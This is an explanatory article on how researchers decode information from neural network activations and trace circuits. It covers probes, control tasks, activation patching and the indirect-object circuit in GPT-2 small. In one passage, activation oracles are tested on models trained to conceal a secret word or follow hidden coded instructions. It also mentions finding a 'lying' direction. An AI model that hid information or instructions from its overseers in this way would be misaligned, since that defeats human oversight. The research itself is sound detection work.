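# Population decoding and circuit analysis as ways of understanding neural networks

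## What are population decoding and circuit analysis?

Population decoding and circuit analysis are two ways of studying how an artificial neural network arrives at its outputs. In population decoding, researchers study what can be predicted from the joint activity of many units in the network, such as the subject of a photograph or the truth of a sentence. In circuit analysis, researchers trace which components of the network pass which signals to which others. They test these findings by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as they expected.

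Both approaches have precedents in neuroscience. Physiologists traced reflexes from neuron to neuron early in the twentieth century, and since the early 2000s researchers have tried to use patterns of brain activity in scans to work out what a person is looking at. Much of the vocabulary and a good part of the disagreement also came from neuroscience.

When a user asks a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. True or false?", the model answers "True". Between the question and the answer, some numbers inside the network must have come to differ from what they would have been for "Porto is the capital of Portugal". Researchers use population decoding to look for that difference, and circuit analysis to work out what produced it and what it went on to affect.

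### Units, vectors and directions

A neural network consists of layers of units, or artificial neurons. For each input, every unit computes a number called its activation. It multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. In symbols, a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x's are the incoming activations, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the task. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, even the people who built a network do not know in advance what its units respond to.

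The activations of one layer form a vector. In a layer of a thousand units, each input produces a vector of a thousand numbers, which is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units. How far a vector lies along a direction is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching weight. A single unit is the direction in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Several directions together span a subspace, a flat region of more than one dimension.

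A made-up example with two units shows why directions matter. Suppose three true statements produce the activations (5, 4), (9, 8) and (2, 1), and three false ones produce (4, 5), (8, 9) and (1, 2). No cut-off on either unit alone separates true from false. But along the direction (1, −1), which means subtracting the second unit's activation from the first's, every true statement scores 1 and every false one scores −1. The information is in the relation between the units, so a researcher who inspected them one at a time would miss it.

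Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, often of several thousand numbers. This vector passes through every layer of the network and is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. The stream's coordinates count as units too.

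Attention heads and MLP blocks do the adding. At each token, an attention head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then brings in information from them according to those weights. This is how information about "Lisbon" can reach the end of the question. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time and is a small, ordinary neural network with a wide middle layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one number for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token. The logit of "True" minus the logit of "False" equals the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, so it is a convenient measure of how strongly the model favors one answer over the other.

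### What a brain scan measures

The idea of reading a population of neurons came to machine learning partly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly, through blood oxygenation. When the neurons in a region become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and normally bring in more oxygen than the neurons use. *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging* explains that the resulting rise in blood oxygenation produces the signal the scanner detects, known as the BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) signal.

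The scanner reports this signal for small blocks of tissue called voxels. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* compares a voxel of the best machines of its day, about 1.5 by 1.5 by 4 millimetres, to a grain of rice, and counts some 150,000 of them in a typical brain. One voxel can stand for "a million or so brain cells", according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*

The fMRI signal pools the activity of many neurons, so it can rise when excitation and inhibition increase together, even if the region's output stays the same. Its strength also depends on how many neurons take part, which makes regions hard to compare. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, attributes these limits to the brain's circuitry and doubts that more powerful scanners will remove them. A voxel's response also doesn't show what a single neuron prefers. *Functional MRI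 of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain* points out that a preference is visible only when a substantial number of neurons in one place share it.

For years, the standard analysis treated each voxel separately. Subjects alternated between rest and a task, and analysts tested whether the signal at each voxel followed the task. This produced a map of coloured blobs showing where activity rose. Mahmoudi, Takerkart and colleagues (2012) point out in *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* that this method assumes the way neighbouring voxels vary together carries no information about the mental function under study. Analysts treated this shared variation as noise and often smoothed it away. The two-unit case above shows that doing so can discard information.

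Multivariate pattern analysis, or MVPA, drops the assumption. It takes the voxels of a region together and looks for patterns that reliably differ between conditions, usually by training a classifier on some of the scans and testing it on the rest. The question changes along with the statistics. Instead of asking which region works harder when people look at faces, the researcher asks whether the pattern in a region tells faces from houses, and the answer can be yes in a region that is equally active for both. (What such an answer entitles anyone to conclude took neuroscientists much longer to sort out.)

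Researchers who record directly from neurons went through a similar change. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an early period in which a cell that responded to faces seemed to explain how brains represent objects. Researchers then turned to population codes, which concern the information many cells carry jointly, and later to how that joint activity develops over time.

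### Two ideas of explanation

These methods reflect two views about what an explanation of thought should contain. The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by the connections among particular nerve cells. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, who showed how a network of simple units could compute together.

In an example task, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, most of which jitter at random while some drift together to the left or right, and reports the direction of the drift by moving its eyes. A Sherringtonian explains the decision as a series of steps, each carried out at a specific place in the brain. Neurons in a visual area each respond to motion in a preferred direction and send signals to neurons in another area. Those neurons add up the evidence over time, and the eyes move when the total for one side reaches a threshold.

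A Hopfieldian describes the same decision as movement through a state space. The activity of many neurons at one instant is a point in that space, just as a layer's activations are. The point moves as evidence comes in. Its position along one direction tracks the strength of the motion evidence, and its position along another tracks the choice. The decision is the region where the point ends up. It hardly matters which neurons the experimenter records, because another sample from the same population should trace much the same path.

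Sherringtonians and Hopfieldians disagree more about what should come first in an explanation than about the facts. Sherringtonians can accept that many neurons carry a signal jointly, provided that each has its own role in the wiring. Hopfieldians explain behaviour through the space of population activity, and use the wiring to explain the shape of that space. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the Hopfieldian emphasis has displaced the Sherringtonian one in much of neuroscience. That may be an overstatement, since Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) still saw enough of a divide to organise a conference session called *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*. The speakers included David Barack and John Krakauer, from whom the two labels come.

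### The same division in artificial networks

*Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), is the best-known statement of the programme of tracing circuits in artificial networks. It takes cell biology after the invention of the microscope as its model, and asks what researchers would learn if they took "individual neurons, even individual weights" seriously and spent thousands of hours following the connections. The work began with InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The paper defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. One example is a unit that detects cars using window and wheel detectors in the previous layer. It responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Such an account can be refuted, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to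 predict the effect of changing its weights.

Single units soon proved hard to analyze because some respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected units each respond to five things, the single weight between them stands for twenty-five possible relations. Partly for this reason, Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, which may or may not line up with one unit. Circuit analysis therefore also studies combinations of units. It differs from population decoding in that it examines how earlier features produce these combinations and which later features they affect.

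In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) explicitly adopt the Hopfieldian view. They associate circuit research with the Sherringtonian view, which in their view has explained simple mechanisms but struggled with complex ones. They propose working from the top down, treating representations as the basic object of study and setting aside lower-level mechanisms. Their programme covers both reading and controlling representations.

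The reading half of representation engineering uses a procedure modeled on brain scans, called linear artificial tomography. The experimenter designs a stimulus and a task, collects the network's activity, and fits a linear model to it. To find a concept such as truthfulness, the experimenter presents statements that vary in truthfulness, in a prompt that asks the network to consider how truthful each one is. To find a function such as lying, the experimenter compares a prompt that calls for lying with a reference prompt that does not. The fitted linear model yields a direction, and the control half uses such findings to push the network's activity, and therefore its output, one way or the other. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the field into the same two steps. Representation engineering therefore includes population decoding but goes beyond it, because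 control is an intervention.

Zou and colleagues wrote that the Hopfieldian view did not yet have an analogue in machine learning. This is defensible as a claim about research programmes, but as a claim about methods it is harder to reconcile with their own survey of earlier work. There they describe the linear probe, a small model trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations, as a common tool.

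They also doubt that circuits could fully explain networks even in principle, because some networks keep working after entire layers are removed. This evidence does not justify so strong a doubt. Such a network's computation may be spread thinly over many layers, but the network may also contain spare components that take over, and a circuit diagram can include those. Their practical objection, that finding circuits took a great deal of manual effort, is weaker now than it was in 2023.

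### Where the comparison with imaging breaks down

Researchers can directly record the activation of every unit in an artificial network, for as many inputs as they like. They cannot do this with a brain, where one measurement may stand in for the activity of a million cells. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who works on artificial networks, lists further advantages. The recordings have no noise, and the network does not tire. Researchers can also read the weights, whereas even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. Different laboratories can study the same unit in the same network, while neuroscientists soon lose access to the neurons they have recorded.

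The same text fed through the same weights gives the same activations, up to rounding error, so experiments can be repeated almost exactly. A chatbot may still word its answer differently from one day to the next, because it usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities the network computes. Experimenters can also change any activation, and setting one unit to zero while leaving the rest alone takes a line or two of code. Neuroscientists can silence or excite neurons with light, a technique called optogenetics, but Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, observes that artificial networks allow more control than experimenters have over even the simplest animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*.

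The advantage for population decoding is that a researcher who finds a pattern can immediately alter it. Neuroscientists who cannot explain their data may blame input from a region they did not record. Researchers studying an artificial network do not have that excuse, so Lindsay concludes that if their explanation fails, the fault lies with their methods of analysis or their idea of what an explanation should look like.

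Although researchers can change any part of a network, they can't try every combination of changes. Just 100 units have about 10³⁰ subsets that one might silence. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on the exchange of methods between neuroscience and machine learning, reports that in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to comprehensively understand a network's circuits grows exponentially with its size. Researchers therefore have to choose what to look for, and they choose differently in population decoding than in circuit analysis.

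### Two sets of questions about one answer

To study the model that judges statements, a researcher who favours decoding would start by collecting a few hundred true and false statements. She would run each through the model, store the residual stream at the last token after every layer, and train a probe to tell the true statements from the false ones. She would then check at which layer the difference first becomes decodable, whether one direction is enough or a subspace is needed, and whether a direction found with statements about capitals also separates true from false statements about arithmetic. She would also need to include statements that the model gets wrong, to test whether the probe tracks the truth of the statement or only the answer the model is about to give.

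A colleague who favours circuits would start from a single behaviour, the gap between the logits of "True" and "False", and from a pair of inputs that differ as little as possible, such as the sentences about Lisbon and Porto. He would ask which attention heads bring information about the city and the country to the end of the question, and whether an MLP block supplies the link between Portugal and its capital. He would also look for where the network compares that capital with the city in the sentence, and which component then raises one logit over the other. To test a guess, he might use activation patching, which means copying one component's activation from the Lisbon run into the Porto run to see whether the answer flips. Or he might use ablation, which means removing the component's contribution altogether.

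Neither could simply adopt the other's result. Her probe might find a direction in one layer that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly, even though no later component uses it. He might explain the role of every attention head in the model's verdict on Lisbon, and so learn how the model looks up capitals, without knowing whether it judges "Seven is a prime number" the same way.

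## How is information decoded from the activity of many units?

Probes are the main tool of population decoding. Fitting one takes minutes, but the choices around it are harder, because a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the property it is supposed to detect.

### A probing study, step by step

A researcher who wants to decode truth from a language model starts with labelled statements. Anything that correlates with the labels could also explain the probe's success. If her true statements mostly mention famous cities, a probe that detects fame will look like a probe for truth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of parts of speech, which a probe may predict from how common a word is. She can guard against this by using each city and each country equally often in true and false statements, so that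 neither name alone predicts the label. For example, she would include both "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" and "Lisbon is the capital of Norway".

Next she chooses the last token position, because only there is the whole statement available. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "Lisbon" cannot reflect which country follows. She doesn't know in advance which layer to use, so she stores the vector after every layer. With 600 statements and a residual stream of 4,000 units, each layer produces a table of 600 rows and 4,000 columns.

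She then fits a probe to each table. Barez and colleagues write the linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b hold the numbers that training adjusts, and g turns the result into a prediction. For a true-or-false question W shrinks to a single row of weights, w, and the usual choice is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, and p is the probability the probe assigns to "true". Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.

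The penalty matters because the probe has 4,000 weights and only 600 statements. A linear probe with more weights than examples can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. She therefore can't use accuracy on the training statements as evidence and has to test the probe on statements it has not seen.

What a decoder's success on new data shows depends on how those data differ from the training data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, discuss a decoder that tells cats from dogs in brain activity. If it is trained on particular photographs and tested on new recordings of the same photographs, it should succeed even on signals from the retina, since any two images produce different patterns there. Testing whether the patterns separate the categories requires photographs of other cats and dogs. Rerunning an old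 input through an artificial network adds nothing, because the activations are the same. The weakest useful test therefore uses new statements, and the researcher should keep all the statements about one city in either the training set or the test set.

A harder test is to try the probe on a different kind of statement. If a probe fitted to statements about capitals also separates "Seven is a prime number" from "Eight is a prime number", geography can't explain its success. If the probe fails, it may have learned something narrower than truth, such as whether a city and a country often appear together in text.

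Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that a decoder's mistakes are hard to interpret in brain data because noisy measurements may cause them. The model's activations have no measurement noise, so if her probe stops at 80% accuracy, either she has too few training statements, her labels don't match the distinction the model makes, or a linear decoder cannot fully extract the property from that layer.

Finally, she plots accuracy on the unseen statements against depth. Barez and colleagues recommend looking at the whole curve as well as its peak, and repeating the study with other random seeds and data splits. The peak alone overstates accuracy because it comes from the best of 200 probes, one for each combination of 40 layers and five token positions, and the best score is partly due to luck. She should therefore pick the best probe on one set of statements and report its accuracy on another. A rise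 in the curve marks the depth at which a linear decoder becomes able to read the property, but only an intervention can show whether later layers use it.

### Why probes are usually linear

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. This restriction is a large part of its appeal, because a neuron, to a first approximation, also computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A single downstream neuron could therefore extract whatever a linear decoder extracts, provided it receives input from enough of the population. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that neuroscientists sometimes call such information "explicit". The same reasoning applies to transformers, where attention heads and MLP blocks begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. A linear probe also yields a direction, w, which a researcher can later remove or amplify.

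A linear probe misses information that isn't encoded linearly. For example, if a property holds exactly when two units have the same sign, the product of their activations is positive only when the property holds, but no weighted sum of the activations separates the two cases. A nonlinear probe, typically a small MLP, can separate them.

Linear probes have nevertheless worked so often that many researchers suspect a general rule, called the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network represents a property as a direction in activation space, and that the position along that direction gives the property's strength. The measurement version of the hypothesis is that a linear probe can read the property, and the intervention version is that moving the activations along the direction changes the property.

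One proposal is that properties can be decoded linearly from deep, nonlinear networks because of how the networks are trained. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) attributes this to the architecture instead. A transformer passes information through linear maps at several places, including the last step, where it converts a vector to logits. Suppose a weighted sum w·h of the activations h gives the value of some property in every context. Then the activations in two contexts with the same value can differ only at right angles to w, so everything relevant to the property lies along w. The argument is valid, but it assumes that the property is linearly decodable, so it can't be used to show that truth, or any other property of interest, is.

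Their experiments provide stronger evidence. In Llama 3 8B, they compared the vector for a class name, such as "France", with vectors for indirect descriptions, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 91.5% of attention heads, the vectors for country names were on average more similar to those for descriptions of the same country than to those for descriptions of other countries. For cartoon characters, the figure was 86%. These results would be expected if different wordings share a direction.

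Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer with an MLP in place of the usual linear output. Its task was to divide numbers modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. Guessing would get about 1%, so the linear probe found some of the information, but most of it was in a form the probe could not decode. In other training runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too.

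The circle fits poorly with the simplest form of the hypothesis because no single direction puts the numbers in order. A linear probe with two outputs can still locate a number on the circle, since the circle lies in a plane. Barez and colleagues mention further findings that curved surfaces describe some concepts better than straight lines do. The hypothesis is easier to defend if it covers many properties rather than all of them, and allows subspaces as well as single directions. Information may still be present in the units' activity when a linear probe fails to decode it.

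### How much of the work does the probe do?

A more powerful probe has the opposite weakness, because it may compute the property itself. If the activations encode only that the sentence contains "Lisbon" and "Portugal", a large MLP with enough training examples could learn for itself which capital belongs to which country. Its accuracy would then reflect what the probe had learned about geography. Barez and colleagues cite an extreme result from 2025, which showed that with a sufficiently complex mapping, researchers can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm of their choosing.

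In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking probes with control tasks. For part-of-speech probes, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

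A linear probe on the first layer of the language model ELMo scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorising random ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo's representations.

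Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer may preserve each word's identity more directly, which would make random tags easier to memorise. If so, low selectivity results partly from the layer, not just the probe.

High selectivity is weaker evidence that a network encodes a property than Barez and colleagues suggest. A probe that guesses parts of speech from word frequency would get no help from frequency on a control task's random tags, so it could be highly selective even though it had learned to use frequency rather than part of speech. Control tasks expose memorisation, but guarding against confounds such as frequency still requires balanced data.

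Tiago Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). It rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality:

I(Y; h(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

X is the sentence, Y is the property, and h(X) is the activations that the network computes from the sentence. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that no layer can hold more information about the property than the sentence does. If a layer is invertible, so that one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, the two sides are equal. Such a layer holds exactly as much information about truth or grammar as the raw text, even in an untrained network.

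Pimentel and colleagues concluded that anyone estimating information should use the best probe available, because a weaker one underestimates it. Hewitt and Liang's advice sounds like the reverse, but it suits a different purpose. For someone studying how a network processes its input, the total amount of information is less interesting than how easily it can be extracted. The total can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer, but later layers can make the information easier to extract. (The information at a single token can still rise, as attention brings it in from other tokens.) Linear-probe accuracy plotted against depth is a reasonable rough measure of how easy extraction is.

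Elena Voita and Ivan Titov offered a finer measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). For example, suppose two people have the activations for 1,000 statements, but only one has the true-or-false labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If half the statements are true and the activations are no help, this takes 1,000 bits. In the "online" version of the method, the sender transmits a small first batch of labels uncompressed. Both people train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels are sent. Each compressed label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigned to it. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when p is 0.99.

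The total, called the description length, depends on how good the probe becomes and how many examples it needs to get there. Suppose the probes on two layers both eventually reach 95% accuracy, but one does so after 50 labels while the other is still at chance after 500. The slower probe's code is roughly 300 bits longer. Voita and Titov found that random tags needed much longer codes than real ones, even when a probe's accuracy on the two was similar. Description length also varied less than accuracy with the probe's settings.

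### What a probe's weights mean

Even after a linear probe has passed such checks, its weights can be misleading about which units carry the property. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, using an example with two measurements.

Suppose unit 1 carries a signal plus independent noise, and unit 2 carries only the same noise. Unit 2 alone is useless for decoding the signal, but subtracting it from unit 1 cancels the noise and leaves exactly the signal. The best decoder therefore has the weights (1, −1), which are equal in size even though only unit 1 contains the signal.

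Haufe and colleagues distinguish these weights, which they call an extraction filter, from the activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal shows up in each unit. For a single decoder, one obtains the pattern, up to a scale factor, by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the units. This matrix has each unit's variance on its diagonal and the covariances between units elsewhere. Unit 1 has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, unit 2 has a variance of 1, and the noise they share gives them a covariance of 1. The matrix is therefore ((2, 1), (1, 1)), and the multiplication runs:

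- unit 1: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
- unit 2: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly puts the signal in unit 1 alone.

The introductory example had the same decoder weights, (1, −1), with activations such as (5, 4) for a true statement and (4, 5) for a false one. But in that example, true statements average one more than false ones on the first unit and one less on the second, so the pattern is also (1, −1) and both units carry the signal. We cannot distinguish the two cases by the weights alone.

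A decoder can even give a nearly useless channel more weight than an informative one. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, one channel correlates at 0.83 with the condition to be decoded and the other at 0.04. The best decoder reaches 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. Informative units can also get no weight. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe decoders with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights. If two voxels are equally good, such a decoder may arbitrarily use one and give the other no weight.

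Weights and patterns are the same, up to scale, when the units are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is rarely true of a layer in a language model. Converting weights to a pattern takes little computation, since each entry of the pattern is the covariance between a unit and the probe's output. The conversion doesn't correct a bad probe, so if the probe has learned fame instead of truth, the pattern will show how the units' activity varies with fame.

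Instead of fitting a decoder, many studies of language models use the difference-of-means direction, which is the average activation vector for one class minus the average for the other. Haufe and colleagues would call this a pattern, because it describes how the activations shift when the property changes. It gives no weight to units that only help cancel noise, so it is often a worse decoder than fitted weights. In the example with shared noise, the direction is (1, 0), so its output includes all of unit 1's noise and correlates with the signal at about 0.71, compared with 1 for the weights (1, −1).

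The distinction also matters when researchers want to change a network's output. Barez and colleagues list both probe weights and differences of means as ways to construct a steering vector, which researchers add to the activations to shift the output. In the shared-noise example, adding the difference of means raises unit 1, just as a stronger signal would. Adding the probe's weights would also lower unit 2, which no change in the signal does.

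### Decoders that answer in words

Each of these probes tests for one property, which the researcher has to choose in advance and label data for. Other decoders avoid this. The logit lens takes a vector from an intermediate layer, applies the model's final step to it and lists the tokens with the highest logits. It needs no training, but it assumes that the layer represents information in the format the output step uses. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but according to Barez and colleagues it tends to skip intermediate steps and show the model's eventual answer. With Patchscopes, a method from 2024, the researcher copies the vector into a second prompt and has the model describe its content. The model wasn't trained to interpret vectors inserted this way, so the description may distort or omit some of the content.

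LatentQA, also from 2024, trains one model to answer questions about another model's activations. The training data consist of activations, questions about them and the correct answers. In one example, a user tells a model to put "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" into its next reply. The model being trained receives the activations from this instruction, without the text, and learns to answer questions about how the assistant will write.

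Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training to about a million examples. Some are questions about a model's hidden instructions, some are yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement is true, and the rest require the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations it receives. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with some additional training. Its prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation vector, and early in its own processing the vector v is added to the placeholder's activation h at matching strength:

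h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. After that, the researcher simply types a question.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that conceal information. Some of these models had learned to hint at a word, such as "moon", but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On another test, with hidden instructions in coded form, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method of this kind scored 52%. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles often guess wrongly and, because they were not trained to express uncertainty, answer even when they have little information.

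*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) passes activations through a bottleneck. An encoder compresses them into a few active concepts from a larger set, and a decoder predicts the text that comes next from those concepts. This stage of training needs only ordinary web text, so nobody has to write questions and answers.

Verbal decoders raise a serious concern in the dispute over probe complexity, because they are probes with billions of weights and knowledge from their own training. A verbal decoder could reconstruct the prompt from the other model's activations, then use that knowledge to answer the question itself. Its answer would be fluent and often correct, but would reveal almost nothing about what the other model had computed.

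In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether decoders need the activations to answer questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With activations from Llama 3, a decoder trained by the LatentQA method answered 64% correctly on average, and Patchscopes 38%. An ordinary copy of Llama 3 that saw only the original text also scored 64%. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from one layer's activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama 3. It got 82% of the currencies right, compared with 79% for the decoder that read the activations, and 76% of the athletes' sports, compared with 84%.

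The reconstruction was accurate when it used the vectors of all the tokens and less accurate when it used only one. A layer was therefore close to invertible in practice for the short prompts in this test. Pimentel and colleagues' objection applies here, because if the prompt can be recovered from a layer, decoding a correct answer from that layer is not evidence that the network had computed it.

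To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the model under study, but not the decoder, on their biographies. When the biographies matched what the names suggested, the LatentQA decoder gave the right country of origin 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the attributes were shuffled among the people, and to zero when the attributes were made up. Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the decoder but not the model under study on the facts. The decoder then gave correct answers for between 12% and 45% of the attributes, although the activations could not have contained them. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

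Karvonen and colleagues knew of this problem and ran their own version of the invented-people test. Their oracles scored about 14% on openly available models, where an untrained decoder scored about 5%, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Neither these modest results nor the discovery of secret words can come from the prompt alone, because the prompt did not contain the answers. Activation oracles do sometimes extract what a model has learned, but it is hard to know when they are doing so.

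Later tests of activation oracles on tasks closer to practical use were discouraging. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confident but invented ones when the researchers pressed for detail. Many apparent successes were paraphrases of nearby text. A post on the same work, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, attributes this to the training data, in which about 600,000 examples reward the oracle for identifying neighbouring words. By late 2026, Barez and colleagues described such failures as severe and prevalent in existing systems.

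*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes training data designed so that reconstructing the text no longer helps the decoder, which modestly reduced vagueness and invention. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) instead makes the reconstruction explicit. One model turns an activation into text without seeing any question, and another answers from that text alone, so a reader can inspect the basis for the answer. Li and colleagues suggest a test that would suit any of these systems. It uses inputs to which the decoder and the model under study would give different answers, and checks whether the decoder changes its answer when it receives the other model's activations.

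## How is a circuit found and tested?

A circuit is a claim about which components of a network carry out a task, which of them pass signals to which others, and what each one does. Researchers can be right about one part of the claim and wrong about another, and finding the components usually takes less time than working out their roles.

In a language model, the nodes of a circuit are components such as attention heads, MLP blocks or single units, and the edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. Researchers often count the same head at two token positions as two nodes, because it may be useful at only one of them.

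### Ablation and patching

When a researcher ablates a component, later components still need some input from it, so she has to choose a value to replace its output.

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, which can do damage unrelated to the information the component carries. If a unit's activation is always between 9 and 11, the rest of the network has adapted during training to a value of about 10, so a zero may disrupt it far more than any real input would. Mean ablation uses the average activation over a set of inputs, about 10 in this example, which removes what varies from input to input and keeps what is constant. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another, randomly chosen input. The network really produces that value, but it also brings in information about the other input, so researchers average the result over many draws.

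The type of ablation can affect the results. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a different type of ablation may lead to a different circuit for the same model and task. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit analysis, reports that the choice can even reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

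In activation patching, researchers call the input that produces the answer of interest the clean one, and its altered partner the corrupted one. Here the question about Lisbon is clean and the question about Porto is corrupted. Suppose the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False" is 3 for Lisbon and −1 for Porto. The researcher runs the Porto question again, but replaces one attention head's output with its output from the Lisbon run, and the difference rises to 2. The patch has recovered this share of the gap between the two runs:

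(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

The shares that different heads recover don't have to add up to 100%, and a second head might also recover 75%. Recovering 75% therefore doesn't mean that the first head is responsible for three quarters of the behavior.

Patching also works in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Restoring a clean activation tests whether the component's signal is enough to recover the answer, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the answer depends on that signal. The results can differ, for example when two heads both supply the city. If later components need only one of the heads, restoring either recovers the answer, and corrupting either one alone leaves it intact. If later components need both, restoring one head doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting one is enough to lose it. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss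 a component.

Neither direction detects a component whose output is the same for both inputs. A head that recognises true-or-false questions would show no effect in this experiment, even if the network could not answer without it.

A patched head can affect the output directly, or through any later component that uses its output. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates these routes. To measure the effect of a sender head on one receiver, which may be a later head or the logits, they took these steps:

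1. Run the network on the original sentence and on an altered one, and store all the activations.
2. Run the original again with the sender's activation from the altered sentence. Hold every other attention head at its original value, let the MLP blocks recompute, and record what the receiver would now get as input.
3. Run the original once more, change only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and measure the output.

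### A circuit for choosing between two names

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to study GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They wanted to know how it completes sentences like "While Mary and John were working at the office, John gave a book to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object, which one can find by discarding the name that occurs twice.

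GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

The circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven groups. Each head matters only at certain token positions, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all head and token position pairs.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
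|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record at "were" that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to attend to "were" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, bring over information about the repeated name and turn the name movers away from it |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the end, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
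| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

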